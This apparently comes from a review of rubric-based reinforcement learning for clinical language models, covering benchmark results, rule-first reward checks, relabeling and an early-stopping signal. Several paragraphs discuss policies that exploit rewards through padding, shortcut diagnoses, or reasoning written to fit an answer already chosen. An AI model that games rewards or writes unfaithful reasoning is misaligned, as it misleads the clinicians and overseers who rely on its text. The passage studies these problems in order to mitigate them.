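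On the hardest HealthBench conversations, this method raised a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy score from 10.56 with ordinary GRPO to 13.02. Removing the evidence checks lowered the score by 1.22 points, and freezing the rubric lowered it by 3.17. But a GRPO variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation reached 13.28 without any of these changes. Each result came from one training run, so repeat runs could easily change the ranking.

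### Rules, fresh labels and knowing when to stop

When a task has a definite answer, a program can do some of the judging. For diagnoses, Li and colleagues first matched disease codes by rule and used a model only for cases that rules handle badly, such as synonyms and incomplete labels. Adding the model improved QuarkMed's diagnostic performance by 3 percentage points over rules alone. They put the rules first to limit reward hacking, but the 3-point gain doesn't show whether this worked. For open-ended answers, they collected responses that exploited the helpfulness reward, for example by being too long, had people relabel them, and used the new labels to retrain the reward model.

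A developer can also stop training before the exploitation gets worse. Mahmoud and colleagues had the policy answer with the rubric in its prompt, then compared how likely it was to write those answers with and without the rubric. The two probabilities should converge as the policy learns what the rubric requires. The gap between them closely tracked the panel's scores (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97) and indicated a stopping point within 100 steps of the panel's. The method needs no outside judge, but it can't detect a fault in the rubric.

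These methods also cannot supply medical knowledge that the judge lacks. Miao and colleagues give this as a reason why *C-MIG* uses the likelihood of the right diagnosis instead of a rubric judge.

### Evidence that clinical quality improves

The best evidence that training on written criteria improves care is still that clinicians preferred the *ResidencyRL* model in a blinded comparison. The model may have avoided the worst of the padding because its training penalized missed questions and overlong consultations.

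Exam accuracy provides some support that doesn't depend on a judge, and it also rose with the FaithMed criteria of Zhang and colleagues. Fan and Yoon's method raised a model's accuracy on PubMedQA from 52.6% to 78.4%, but one criterion in each of its rubrics contained the right answer, so much of that gain may have come from rewarding correct answers.

### Better reasoning or better text

Rewards for cited evidence, single steps, guideline paths and rubric criteria all leave open whether training improves the reasoning or only the text, because a judge that reads the text can't distinguish the two. If one policy uses the findings to diagnose chlamydia and another reaches that diagnosis by a shortcut, then writes the same explanation, both get the same reward, so the second policy has no incentive to start using the findings.

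Rewarding agreement between the reasoning and the answer, as QuarkMed's training does, doesn't help much. A policy can earn that reward by adjusting its reasoning to fit an answer it would have given anyway.

Text and reasoning can still improve together, as the irrelevant-evidence test in *MedAgent-R1* suggested. That evidence had to come from an intervention, because a higher rubric score could not have shown whether the reasoning had improved along with the text.

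Some researchers worry that rewarding written reasoning can make it a less reliable record of how the model decided, because the policy learns to write whatever scores well. Even so, clinicians still need text that is true and checkable. A doctor can look up whether the urine culture was negative regardless of how the model reached a diagnosis of chlamydia, and an invented symptom such as discharge is dangerous even if the model did base its answer on it.
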